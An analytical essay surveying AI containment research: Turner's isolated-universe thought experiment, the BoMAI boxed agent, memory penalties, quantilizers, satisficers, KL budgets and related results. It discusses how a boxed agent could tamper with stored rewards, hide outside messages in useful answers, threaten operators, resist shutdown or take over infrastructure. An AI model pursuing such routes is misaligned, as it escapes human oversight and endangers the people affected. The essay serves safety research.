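Alex Turner describes full closure in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. His universe has two halves that never interact, with people in one and a very capable AI in the other. The AI's utility adds up across the halves:

U(whole history) = U(people's half) + U(AI's half).

The AI may therefore care about what happens in the people's half. But it can't affect that half, so if it ranks its actions by what they cause, as causal decision theory recommends, the first term has the same expected value for every action and doesn't change which is best. The AI then has no reason to kill people or seek power over them. The domain is closed because there is no outbound path, whatever the AI's goal is about.

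Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on the agent's environment. A badly specified goal could still make the AI's own half worthless, and he concedes that the AI could use its computers to simulate people and torture them. The result also depends on how the AI makes decisions. Under some other decision theories, he says, the AI might commit to minimizing human utility unless the people's half gives it as much utility as possible.

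Now suppose the halves leak, so that the AI's choice of action can shift the expected value of the first term by up to λ. If its best action at home beats every other by more than λ, the leak can't change its choice. If several actions are within λ of the best, the leak may change which one it picks. An AI with millions of ways to get nearly the same result at home probably has top options that differ by very little, so even a tiny λ can affect what it does.

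A commenter on Turner's post points out that people in this world would have to write the AI's goal correctly, send it across once, and never learn what happened. They couldn't watch the AI and correct it, because any information that came back would give the AI a way to affect them. Turner isn't proposing this as a design. An AI needs an outbound path to be useful to people, so a designer who wants closure has to keep the AI's effects from coming back to its goal.

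### Boxed Myopic AI

The most developed attempt to do this relies on timing. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, which shares a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of zero for every remaining step.

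In the causal graph, the room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes. Text BoMAI prints in episode 12 can change the outside world, and that change can affect rewards from episode 13 onwards. But it can't affect the rewards of episode 12, which are the only ones BoMAI was trying to increase when it printed it. As with Armstrong's coin toss, the inbound and outbound paths both exist but never matter to the same decision. BoMAI therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world under the graphical test.

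Cohen and his co-authors claim that BoMAI would keep to its task even if it became omniscient and saw how to take control of its reward. That would satisfy the omniscience half of Yudkowsky's test but not the omnipotence half, because an omnipotent agent could act through the walls.

BoMAI learns how its world works by considering a huge collection of world-models, programs that predict its observations and rewards from its actions, and giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Before each episode, it takes the most probable model and plans to get the most reward according to that model alone. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it.

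Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's episodes become rare, that BoMAI's predictions approach the truth for both its own behaviour and the mentor's, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proofs require the true model of the world to be in the collection, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which is impossible in practice.

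### A path that exists only in the agent's model

A computer stores the episode's rewards, so somebody could change them after the door opens, even though they seem fixed by then. One of BoMAI's models might represent the reward as the number the operator gave, and another might represent it as the number stored in a certain memory cell. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, so BoMAI has no evidence against either. If it planned with the second model, it might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that overwrites the cell with the highest reward.

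Experience tests a model only on the actions the agent takes. A model can therefore be almost perfectly accurate about what BoMAI does and badly wrong about a plan BoMAI has never tried. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a causal diagram don't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on the paths in its own model. A designer who has measured λ in the real room still doesn't know its value in the agent's model. In the memory example that value could be very large, since according to the model an outside process could raise the reward from almost nothing to the maximum.

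Suppose an agent averaged over all its models, and one with 0.1% of the weight implied that tampering would gain 0.5. Tampering would then gain 0.0005 in expectation, if the other models were neutral about it. The false path would act like a weak one, and it would never disappear completely, because a model that keeps predicting correctly never drops to zero weight. BoMAI plans only with the model that has the most weight, so the tampering model has no influence while it ranks second. If it ever ranks first, BoMAI acts as though it were certainly true.

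### A penalty on memory

Cohen and colleagues therefore want BoMAI to favour models without the false path, even when models with it fit the evidence equally well. To do this, they penalize models that need a lot of memory during an episode.

Each model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has one working tape of limited length, ℓ cells, and another of unlimited length that it can use only between episodes. It must output each reward during the episode, so if the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving, the model has to work out those later events using only the short tape. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the episode ends can work out outside events afterward, on the unlimited tape.

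A model that needs ℓ cells of memory has a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, needing 20 more cells makes a model about a million times less probable initially. If β is 0.1, the factor is 10²⁰. The later version in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also gives a model less weight if its machine has more internal states, counting each doubling of their number as one more cell of memory.

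Their theorem concerns "benign" models. A model is benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. The theorem assumes that any non-benign model that predicts BoMAI's actual experience accurately enough needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model does (the space requirements assumption). If so, then as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a benign model after some episode approaches 1.

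The proof uses an earlier result that BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires. From then on, any non-benign model it chose would need more memory than the true model. The proof also uses a bound: for any number c, the chance that the wrong models out-predict the true one by a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c. A small enough β makes the true model's starting weight more than c times the combined starting weight of all the models that need more memory. If that ratio is 1,000 to 1, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to such models forever is below 0.1%.

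A smaller β makes eventual safety more likely but probably delays it. The true model also needs memory, so cruder models that need less start with a higher prior probability. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favor of a model. If the true model needs 100 more memory cells than a cruder one, BoMAI needs 100 bits of evidence to prefer the true model when β is 0.5, and about 664 bits when β is 0.01.

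In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues support the assumption with data on programs that perform above the median on ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard problems for learning agents. For each task, they took the program with the smallest neural network, measured by its widest layer, and compared that width with the number of variables that describe the task. A pendulum task with 3 variables needed a width of 8. Two lunar-lander tasks with 8 variables needed 64 and 128, and two walking-robot tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600.

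They call this evidence preliminary and inconclusive. The tasks also differ in difficulty, which may be why the two walking robots have the same number of variables but differ fourfold in width. They say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data for this. Even that test wouldn't prove the assumption, which covers every sufficiently accurate non-benign model. A single compact exception would make it false, however strong the general trend.

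### Replies to the proposal

Cohen had posted a draft on a forum in 2019 under the title *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. That version penalized computing time instead of memory.

One participant argued that the theorem didn't need special treatment of false memory models. Whenever such a model changes BoMAI's behaviour, it also makes a prediction that the true model doesn't, and it loses weight when that prediction fails. This can happen only finitely many times, so BoMAI eventually stops acting on false paths anyway. Cohen answered that BoMAI would then become safe through trial and error with unsafe plans, and that he wanted a result that didn't need dangerous behaviour along the way. The participant replied that this aim was stronger than what the theorem established, and that many other things could cause the same trouble as memory.

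The exchange exposes a weakness in a guarantee that holds only eventually. If any open path is too much, then so is a finite number of attempts to use one, because a single attempt could succeed. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before BoMAI is safe. The papers argue informally that it will be safe much earlier. BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this, and long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

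Another participant had no faith in the box and thought BoMAI's safety depended on how easy the operator is to manipulate. If manipulation is easy, BoMAI can get its reward that way and won't try anything harder, provided it doesn't care about going from 99.98% to 99.99% certainty, a condition meant to exclude the cauldron problem. If manipulation is hard, BoMAI has a strong incentive to gain whatever power it needs. Cohen, who designed BoMAI, disagreed and treated closure as all or nothing. He said that BoMAI is safe because it lacks outside goals, which holds "if and only if the box is secure", and that for an insecure box he would reach the same conclusion as his critic.

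Participants also asked whether closure might fail without any physical leak. BoMAI in episode 117 might cooperate with BoMAI in episodes 116 and 118 because each expects the others to reason the same way, and so pursue a long-term goal. Cohen replied that BoMAI uses causal decision theory and considers only the effects of its actions. Turner's example depends on the same condition.

The rule that ends the episode when the door opens can also give BoMAI a reason to answer falsely. One commenter imagines an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, saying so would make the operator leave and BoMAI would lose the rest of its reward, so it would answer no. Cohen replied that BoMAI suits only tasks that the operator can turn into a reward without leaving the room.

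The operator's expectations about the outside world can also affect the episode. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. The damage would come too late to affect the reward, but fear of it could influence the operator during the episode. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

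### A small leak in the sealed room

Suppose the room is slightly insecure, so that in one episode out of ten thousand, an outside process that BoMAI started can affect its reward before the episode ends. The theorem then no longer applies. The rewards now depend very slightly on outside events that BoMAI causes, so barring a coincidence, the perfectly accurate model is itself non-benign. The space requirements assumption would require this model to use more memory than itself, which is impossible. A leak of one in a billion would have the same effect, because a model is either benign or not.

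BoMAI's behaviour needn't change so abruptly. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI normally earns a reward of 0.9 at each. It could spend the first step on a message that starts something outside, and earn nothing for that step. If the leak is open, the reward for each of the other 99 steps rises from 0.9 to 1, a total gain of 9.9. But if the leak is open only one time in ten thousand, the expected gain is about 0.001, far less than the 0.9 BoMAI gives up to send the message. BoMAI does better to keep working unless the leak is open at least about 900 times as often.

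But BoMAI might be able to hide the message in an answer that the operator finds just as useful. It would then lose no reward by including the message, so an expected gain of 0.001 would be enough reason to do so. In a perfectly sealed room, the answers with and without the message would earn the same reward and BoMAI would choose between them arbitrarily, but with any leak it prefers the answer with the message.

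So the view is right about actions that don't require the agent to give up anything it values, because even the smallest leak makes an otherwise indifferent agent prefer one action to another. When acting outside does require a sacrifice, a weaker leak gives the agent less reason to act, and below some strength it gives none. An agent that can write any text it likes will often be able to act outside without a sacrifice, but a thermostat that can only open and shut one valve may not.

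## The view that a weak path gives a real margin

Some people expect most agents to behave like that thermostat. They accept that a weak path gives an agent some reason to act outside its domain, but think the reason is usually too small to change what it does. Several results that support this view come from economics and the control of networks.

### What acting outside costs

A participant in an online discussion of narrow goals would like something tasty to eat every day, and grants that becoming dictator of the Earth would make this more certain. The participant doesn't try because a coup is risky and there are far easier ways to get good food. The controller of the 23 °C room likewise has no reason to try for control whenever q × value of control is less than what it would give up by trying.

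The same participant said this could fail because some minds might find it much easier to take over the world, and others might seriously underestimate how hard it is.

Greater ability does reduce most of what an agent loses by using a leak. In the ventilation example, the controller would gain 0.001 by probing the network but lose 0.01 by neglecting the room for days. A controller that works ten times as fast loses only 0.001 and breaks even. One that works a hundred times as fast gains 0.0009 overall. If only speed changes, the weakest leak worth using is 0.01 divided by the speed-up. Skill can also lower the risk of shutdown. If meddling raises the chance of shutdown by two percentage points, the controller loses 0.018. If it hides the meddling well enough that the chance rises by only a tenth of a point, it loses 0.0009, which is less than it gains.

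Underestimating the difficulty matters because an agent acts on its own estimate of q. The message about the ventilation wasn't worth sending at a 5% chance of success, but a controller that estimates the chance at 50% will send it anyway. A margin therefore has to allow for overconfident agents as well as capable ones.

The effort ordinarily needed to use a weak path gives a margin only for a particular agent at a particular time. To make the margin last, designers would have to add a penalty that doesn't shrink as the agent improves. Another participant in the discussion proposed something similar for a street lamp.

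### A street lamp with a tolerance band

The discussion had started with the remark that a system trying to keep a street corner at a constant level of light might dislike the sun because it rises and sets every day. An engineer answered that nobody would specify constant light, and that a sensible designer would ask for a broad range of acceptable levels. The engineer wouldn't be surprised by street lamps that also work as parasols, but would be surprised by one that planned to destroy the sun.

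A band makes most outside variation irrelevant. Suppose the weather makes the room's temperature vary around 23 °C, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of a degree. Suppose also that each year has a one-in-ten chance of a ten-hour power cut that cools the room by two degrees in the first hour. The controller's expected loss per year depends on the band as follows.

| Band | Lost to weather | Lost to power cuts |
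|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 °C | about 400 hours | 0.98 hours |
| ±1 °C | about 33 minutes | 0.95 hours |
| ±1.5 °C | under a tenth of a second | 0.93 hours |

A wider band almost removes the leak that is small and frequent, and hardly affects the one that is large and rare.

Another participant replied to the engineer by pointing to large, rare events. People might decommission the lamp or the road, or waste energy the lamp will need later, and an asteroid might hit the corner. In this participant's version, the lamp gets rid of humanity within a week and then keeps the street at the lower end of its acceptable band for a trillion years. Widening the band doesn't reduce any of these threats. Ordinary weather also still has some chance of pushing the street out of the band, and a maximizer that can remove a tenth of a second of expected loss without giving anything up will do so, as the broomstick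 did with its cauldron.

An agent that is penalized for using energy also has a reason to stay near the lower end of the band, where a small gust is enough to push it out. It will keep some distance from the edge, but only as much as is worth the energy. It therefore gives up some of the room that the designer left for disturbances in order to save energy.

In the engineer's full design, the lamp maximizes F − G. F rewards light at the detectors, is flat across the band, and counts only the next five years. G is a penalty that rises faster and faster with the resources the lamp uses. The engineer expects this lamp to resist an early shutdown, since that is more likely to be hostile than authorized, and to think about asteroids. But thinking also uses resources, so the lamp stops considering a threat once it expects no remedy to be worth the penalty. It would reject even a plan that was certain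 to work if the penalty exceeded the value of the light saved. For example, if a year of good light is worth 1 and some disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the corner, preventing the disaster gains at most five millionths over five years, so the lamp ignores any plan with a larger penalty.

A more capable lamp needs fewer units of resources, but the penalty per unit stays the same. A critic pointed out that the lamp might work on G instead. It could play the stock market, buy a generator to make its own thinking free, and then take over the world to protect its generators. Or it could build a copy of itself without the resource monitor. The engineer replied that money counts as a resource once the lamp spends it on its goal, wherever the money came from. The engineer admitted that "resources directed towards this goal" is hard to define for a machine, but argued that an AI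 able to make such plans would already have solved that problem.

Even if the lamp understands the definition, it may not apply it. The margin depends on the meter counting what the designers intended. If the lamp can change the reading, the meter is an inbound path, and the strength of that path is the largest penalty the meter can apply.

### Weak links in the short run and the long run

Economists often study one market as if the rest of the economy didn't change. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, worked out when this is reasonable. They studied nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. Each group behaves almost as if the others didn't exist in the short run, but the weak links matter in the long run, though only through one overall number for each group.

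Their example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Within hours, the cubicles in any one room reach nearly the same temperature. The rooms take days to reach a common temperature, and during that time one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes.

Suppose two equal, unheated rooms start at 23 °C and 15 °C. Temperature differences within each room halve every hour, while the gap between the rooms shrinks by 1% an hour. After ten hours the differences within each room have fallen to about a thousandth of what they were, but the gap between the rooms is still 7.2 degrees. After 500 hours, or three weeks, the gap is 0.05 degrees and both rooms are at about 19 °C. If the wall insulated ten times as well, this would take ten times as long, but the rooms would still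 end up at 19 °C, so the weaker link delays the effect without making it smaller. An agent could therefore ignore the room next door if its goal covered only today, but not if it covered the whole year.

A heater changes the result, because it keeps undoing the effect of the leak. Suppose it closes half the gap to 23 °C every hour, the neighbouring room stays at 15 °C, and the wall passes 1% of the difference between the rooms. The temperature T settles where the two effects balance:

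0.5 × (23 − T) = 0.01 × (T − 15),

which gives about 22.84 °C. That is inside the half-degree band, so the cold room next door never costs the controller a point. The room leaves the band only if the wall passes more than about 3.3% an hour. If nothing else disturbs the room and electricity is free, λ is exactly zero below that figure, although heat is still leaking. Even a maximizer then has no reason to warm the neighbour's room.

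This margin doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more capable, but it depends on how bad conditions outside can get. If the neighbouring room could fall to −20 °C, the wall would have to pass less than about 0.6% an hour. If disturbances have no upper limit, λ stays above zero.

The heater also shows that a link's effect depends on more than its strength. The same wall makes little difference to a heated room but, given time, determines the temperature of an unheated one. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the accuracy of Ando and Simon's approximation to the strongest coupling between groups and to two properties of the groups themselves: their conditioning (roughly, how sensitive a group is to small changes) and their indecomposability (how strongly a group's parts are connected).

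Fisher and Ando (1962) state the margin in general form in a footnote to *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*. However closely one wants a weakly linked system to behave like one with no such links, the links can have some strength above zero and still be weak enough, provided the match need not be exact. They add that, strictly, the theorems were known to hold only for linear relations, though Fisher had since extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems.

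Fisher and Ando were writing about social science, but their proviso fits optimizers well. If an agent ignores differences below some size, its standard is approximate, and some leaks are weak enough for it to ignore. The theorem offers no such margin for a maximizer choosing between two equally good plans, because its standard is exact.

### Influence that fades with distance

A domain might also be safe because the rest of the world is far away. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) make this idea precise in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*. They wanted to train large networks of agents, such as traffic lights or phones that share access points, without modeling the whole network for each agent.

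Each agent in the model is a node with its own state and reward. Its next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its direct neighbours. It chooses its actions based only on its own state. The value of the agent's position is the total reward it can expect, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay, so a γ closer to 1 means a more patient agent.

Now change everything more than κ links away from the agent, and leave everything nearer as it was. The exponential decay property holds if this changes the agent's value by at most

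c × ρ^(κ+1),

where c is a positive constant and ρ is below 1. Qu and his co-authors prove that every network of this kind has the property with ρ = γ and, for rewards between 0 and 1, c = 1/(1 − γ).

The proof relies on influence traveling at most one link per step. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) explains that what happens at a node after t steps depends only on the starting states and actions within t links of it. A change more than κ links away therefore can't affect the agent before step κ + 1. The rewards from that step onward total at most γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ), which is the bound. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) restates the result in the same form.

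With κ = 50 and γ = 0.9, the agent's total reward can't exceed 10, and everything more than 50 links away can change it by at most 0.046, less than half a percent. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100 and the bound is about 60. κ would have to be about 530 to bring that bound below half a percent. The links are the same in both cases. The bound allows for influence that arrives at full strength, and it is small for the impatient agent only because that agent discounts rewards 51 steps away so heavily.

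An agent that uses a distant variable has to wait for its own influence to reach the variable and for the effect to come back. Qu and his co-authors don't discuss this round trip, but their reasoning applies to it. If the variable is 51 links away, the round trip takes at least 102 steps, so the effect on the agent's value is at most 0.0002 out of 10 with γ = 0.9, and about 36 out of 100 with γ = 0.99.

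A patient agent can still have a strong margin if the effects of past events on its surroundings fade quickly. If each node's difference from its long-run behaviour is at most c′μ^t after t steps, then ρ falls to γμ. With γ = 0.99, μ = 0.9 and c′ = 1, the bound at 50 links drops from 60 out of 100 to about 0.05.

Without discounting, the guarantee doesn't hold in general. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, study agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. They point out that such networks can encode some of the hardest known combinatorial problems, so influence can't always fade with distance, but they prove that it does if the links are weak enough. Let C be the most that changing one node's present state can change the probabilities for another node's next state. Each node's total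 is the sum of C over its neighbours plus a similar figure for the node's effect on itself. If every total is at most some ρ below 1, the exponential decay property holds with that ρ and c = 1/(1 − ρ).

For example, if a node has an effect of 0.4 on itself and each of four neighbours has an effect of 0.1 on it, the sum is 0.8. Everything more than 50 links away can then change the node's value by at most about 0.00006. If each neighbour's effect doubles to 0.2, the sum is 1.2 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Here a threshold on the strength of each link does give a margin, even for an agent with unlimited patience. Qu and colleagues also found that randomly generated networks usually have the decay property, but this is less reassuring for a network that a capable agent could have rearranged.

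All these theorems assume a fixed network and measure distance in links. The power company is forty kilometres from the room, but it is one link away if the controller can telephone it. An agent that can open an account, hire a contractor or send an email can create such links. Distance is therefore a good margin only for an agent that can't add links to the network.

A related result concerns how well an agent needs to understand the outside. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, use the example of a planetary rover that sometimes gets a route plan from a satellite. The satellite's decisions may depend on its battery, its other rovers and much else. But all the rover needs to predict is whether a plan will arrive at the next step. If it predicts this slightly wrongly and plans accordingly, it loses at most

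2h² × |R| × ε,

where h is the number of steps, |R| is the largest reward in one step, and ε is the worst error in the predicted probabilities, added up over the possible outside events.

Congeduti and colleagues studied how accurate a prediction has to be. Their bound also suggests that an agent gains little from studying an outside world that hardly varies, because it can treat that world as constant with almost no loss. But this guarantee weakens as the task gets longer. With ε = 0.001 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the bound on lost reward is 0.2 out of a possible 10 over ten steps and 20 out of 100 over a hundred. At 500 steps the bound equals the maximum total reward, so it guarantees nothing.

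In one of their test cases, a traffic light controls one of four intersections and tries to keep its own queue short. The cars it lets through may affect the other lights, which in turn affect how many cars come back. An exact summary of the outside influence includes this feedback loop, and the best policy for the summarized problem is also the best policy for the full one. The light could therefore learn to manage traffic elsewhere to shorten its own queue, without ever modelling the other intersections.

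### Paths that training never rewarded

So far the agent has known about the leak or could work it out, but a system that learns by trial and error may never find it. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward doesn't automatically become a trained system's goal. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If the system never tampered with its reward, training never strengthened tampering, even if tampering would have earned the maximum reward.

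Turner's argument also applies to leaks, although leaks weren't its subject. Suppose a path is open in one episode out of ten thousand, and a new system tries the action that uses it in one episode out of a million. Over ten million episodes of training, the system would try the action while the path is open 0.001 times on average, so training has about one chance in a thousand of ever rewarding the action.

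A path that is always open but has a small effect is also hard to learn from. Suppose the system's score varies by about 0.1 from one episode to the next for other reasons. A gain of 0.001 then matches the uncertainty in the average score only after about 10,000 episodes, and a gain of 0.0001 only after about a million. A path with a tenth of the effect takes a hundred times as many episodes to discover by averaging scores.

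The main objection is that training strengthens habits more general than the actions it rewarded. The room's controller might earn reward for messaging the staff whenever the heater fails. It could learn "message the staff when the heater fails", or it could learn "get people to remove whatever is making the room cold". Both habits earn the same reward in training, but the second also covers writing to the power company, which no training episode included. A system that has read about power companies doesn't need to discover by accident that writing to one could help.

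The argument also depends on how the system makes its choices. BoMAI, a boxed agent, is designed to plan for the most reward according to the world-model it rates most probable, so it would use a path it had never encountered if that model contained one.

Even if Turner is right about reward, the argument covers only some of the leaks. A controller that has come to care about the room rather than its score has no reason to alter the number in memory. But a power cut would still make the room cold, so it still has a reason to prevent one. The argument applies much better to paths that lead to the reward signal than to those that lead to the thing the agent was rewarded for.

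The unresolved disagreement is largely about how far trained habits carry over to new situations, which experiments on trained systems can test more directly than argument. The calculation above gives a usable margin for a narrow system that learns only from its own trials. But if a system starts with broad knowledge and can plan, the number of trials it would otherwise have needed is little help in predicting what it will do.

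### Limited abilities as well as a limited domain

If a margin holds only for an agent that can't plan very far, hide its actions or make new links, designers might try to keep the agent that way. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a proposal Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends this for systems that would still be very powerful in one field. A Bounded AI can have large effects only in a chosen domain, and those effects must obey constraints. Its builders pick a combination of abilities high enough to be useful but too low, in certain respects, to be catastrophic. Mateusz calls the range of such combinations the Goldilocks Zone.

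One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and tests them on cell cultures. It needs to understand the literature, use search tools and design experiments. It must not be good at modelling human psychology or social dynamics, and must not have the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy person, or an automated system without AI, checks each experiment before the assistant runs it.

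These restrictions reduce q, the chance that an attempt to influence the laboratory's funding, managers or electricity would succeed. They leave λ unchanged, because those things still matter to the assistant's results as much as ever. An assistant that can't persuade anyone gains little from having managers who could double its budget.

Mateusz also wants people to be able to interrupt the system, and expects that in most situations they could still do so reliably if its ability were somewhat above the safe limit, which would leave room for error. But as the off switch on the room's controller showed, a way to interrupt a system can be its strongest inbound path. The proposal relies on the system being unable to use that path, and includes the caveat that safeguards added after training work only if the model can't get around them.

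The proposal discusses a more exotic scheme, in which a scientific AI is trained entirely on text translated into Sumerian. A weaker system translates the AI's output into English, but only if the output is about medical research. To manipulate the staff, the AI would have to trick the translator into tricking them. Manipulation remains possible, but fewer plans achieve it, so the AI has to search harder for one.

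All of this requires that a system can have the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. Mateusz points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can't do much else, and to the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025. AlphaFold is good evidence that some valuable tasks need no general ability. The unevenness of language models is weaker evidence, because new models can quickly close a gap in ability, and Mateusz says it isn't clear how long such gaps will last. He also mentions that people's abilities in different areas tend to be correlated, though someone can have dyslexia or dyscalculia and be otherwise unimpaired.

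The proposal's example of a software engineer shows how hard the separation can be. The engineer should write excellent software but be unable to introduce backdoors deliberately, yet anyone who understands a program well enough to close a security hole can usually see how to open one. A commenter says more generally that the ideal would be an AI that reasons very well in one domain and can't reason about taking over the world. With our present understanding, the commenter adds, it seems hard to get the strong reasoning without also getting the ability to reason about takeover.

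A system can also leave the Goldilocks Zone after its builders have checked it. It may learn more or modify itself, or people may modify it or move it to a different domain. If the building's owner gives the room's controller a web browser to read better weather forecasts, every inbound path is as weak as before, but the controller can now reach many more of the outside sources of those paths.

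## The view that the search should be limited

A margin that rests on an agent's weak abilities disappears when the agent gets better tools. Other writers would therefore put the limit in the agent's decision rule. A maximizer that can act outside without giving anything up will use any inbound path, however weak, so they want an agent that settles for less than the best plan, or one whose objective excludes the outside. Most of these writers were concerned with badly specified goals, but their methods extend naturally to leaks, since a plan that exploits a leak is usually one the designer failed to rule out.

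### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, such as the 0.95 that Arbital suggests for the cauldron. If the controller of the 23 °C room can score 0.99 with its heater and cooler, a threshold of 0.95 removes its incentive to act outside the room. Using the ventilation leak would add 0.001, which the controller doesn't need to reach the threshold.

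This works only if the agent can reach the threshold from inside the domain. Suppose the controller can score at most 0.999 without outside help and the owner sets the threshold at 0.9995. The threshold is slightly too high, so the controller can meet it only by using a leak, however faint.

Even a modest threshold doesn't rule out taking over the power company and then running the heater, since that plan also scores above 0.95. The rule doesn't favour the simpler plan, so the controller's choice depends on which acceptable plan it happens to consider first.

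One plan acceptable to a satisficer is to build a maximizer or become one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a maximizer always achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same goal, and that becoming one may be the easiest plan available to a program that can edit itself. A commenter on his post describes a case where it is the only acceptable plan. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine and then, if she refuses, ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, which would hold out for ten and so expect nine. Another participant replied that an agent that chooses whole strategies in advance could simply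 plan to refuse the nine.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* proposes extra safety criteria for agents like this, including how much they change their environment, how novel their behaviour is and how far they could alter the world. An agent that used these criteria to break ties between acceptable plans would favour the thermostat over the power company. But the safety would then come from the criteria, and the threshold would only leave several acceptable plans to choose from.

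### Sampling from trusted plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better plans in a trusted distribution. The distribution might weight each plan by how likely a person is to follow it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

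Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. (The letter q stood earlier for an attempt's chance of success. From here on it means this fraction.) It drops the other plans and divides the probabilities of those it kept by q, so that they add up to 1. A plan it keeps now has probability D(a)/q, a plan it drops has probability 0, and a plan that straddles the cut-off gets something in between. No plan's probability exceeds D(a)/q. For a type of plan with total trusted probability p, the quantilizer's probability Q is therefore

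Q(type) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ D(a)/q = p/q,

where both sums run over the plans of that type.

Suppose the trusted distribution describes how building engineers would run the room, and one in a million of their plans interferes with the power company. A quantilizer that samples from the best 1% then interferes with probability at most one in 10,000, which is one in a million divided by 1%. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the leak or the effort needed to use it, so it holds even if acting outside takes no effort or nobody knows the leak exists. A more capable quantilizer ranks plans more accurately, but no ranking can raise the probability above the bound.

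The same reasoning limits harm of every kind, including kinds the designer never thought of, as long as the measure of harm is never negative. Since a quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1. MIRI reports that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that offer this guarantee. If no plan may exceed 1/q times its trusted probability, the agent does best by giving the top plans as much probability as allowed until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

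### A budget for departing from trusted behaviour

Developers more often keep a system close to trusted behaviour by limiting its KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the agent chooses plan a with probability P(a), its divergence from the trusted distribution is

KL = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a)).

The logarithm measures how much more likely the agent makes each plan than the trusted distribution does, and the sum averages this over the plans the agent chooses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the agent follows the trusted distribution exactly.

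A limit on this average is much weaker than a limit on each plan. The cheapest way to raise a type of plan from probability p to probability r is to scale up all plans of that type equally and scale down the rest. This uses

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

nats. For p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 0.095, the first term is about 1.09 and the second about −0.09. So an agent with a budget of 1 nat can choose a one-in-a-million type of plan about 9.5% of the time.

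A quantilizer with q = 1/e (about 0.37) is also exactly 1 nat away from the trusted distribution, because it makes every plan it keeps e times as likely and ln e = 1. Yet it chooses the same type of plan at most about 2.7 times in a million. Making the plan rarer hardly tightens the limit set by the budget. If only one trusted plan in a trillion is of that type, the budget still allows it about 4.3% of the time, while the quantilizer's limit falls to about 2.7 in a trillion.

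*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a more extreme result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well with a reward model learned from people's judgements. Training usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, which is meant to limit the damage from mistakes in the reward.

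Whether the penalty helps depends on how often the reward is extremely wrong. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors and the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy may be no more useful than the original model.

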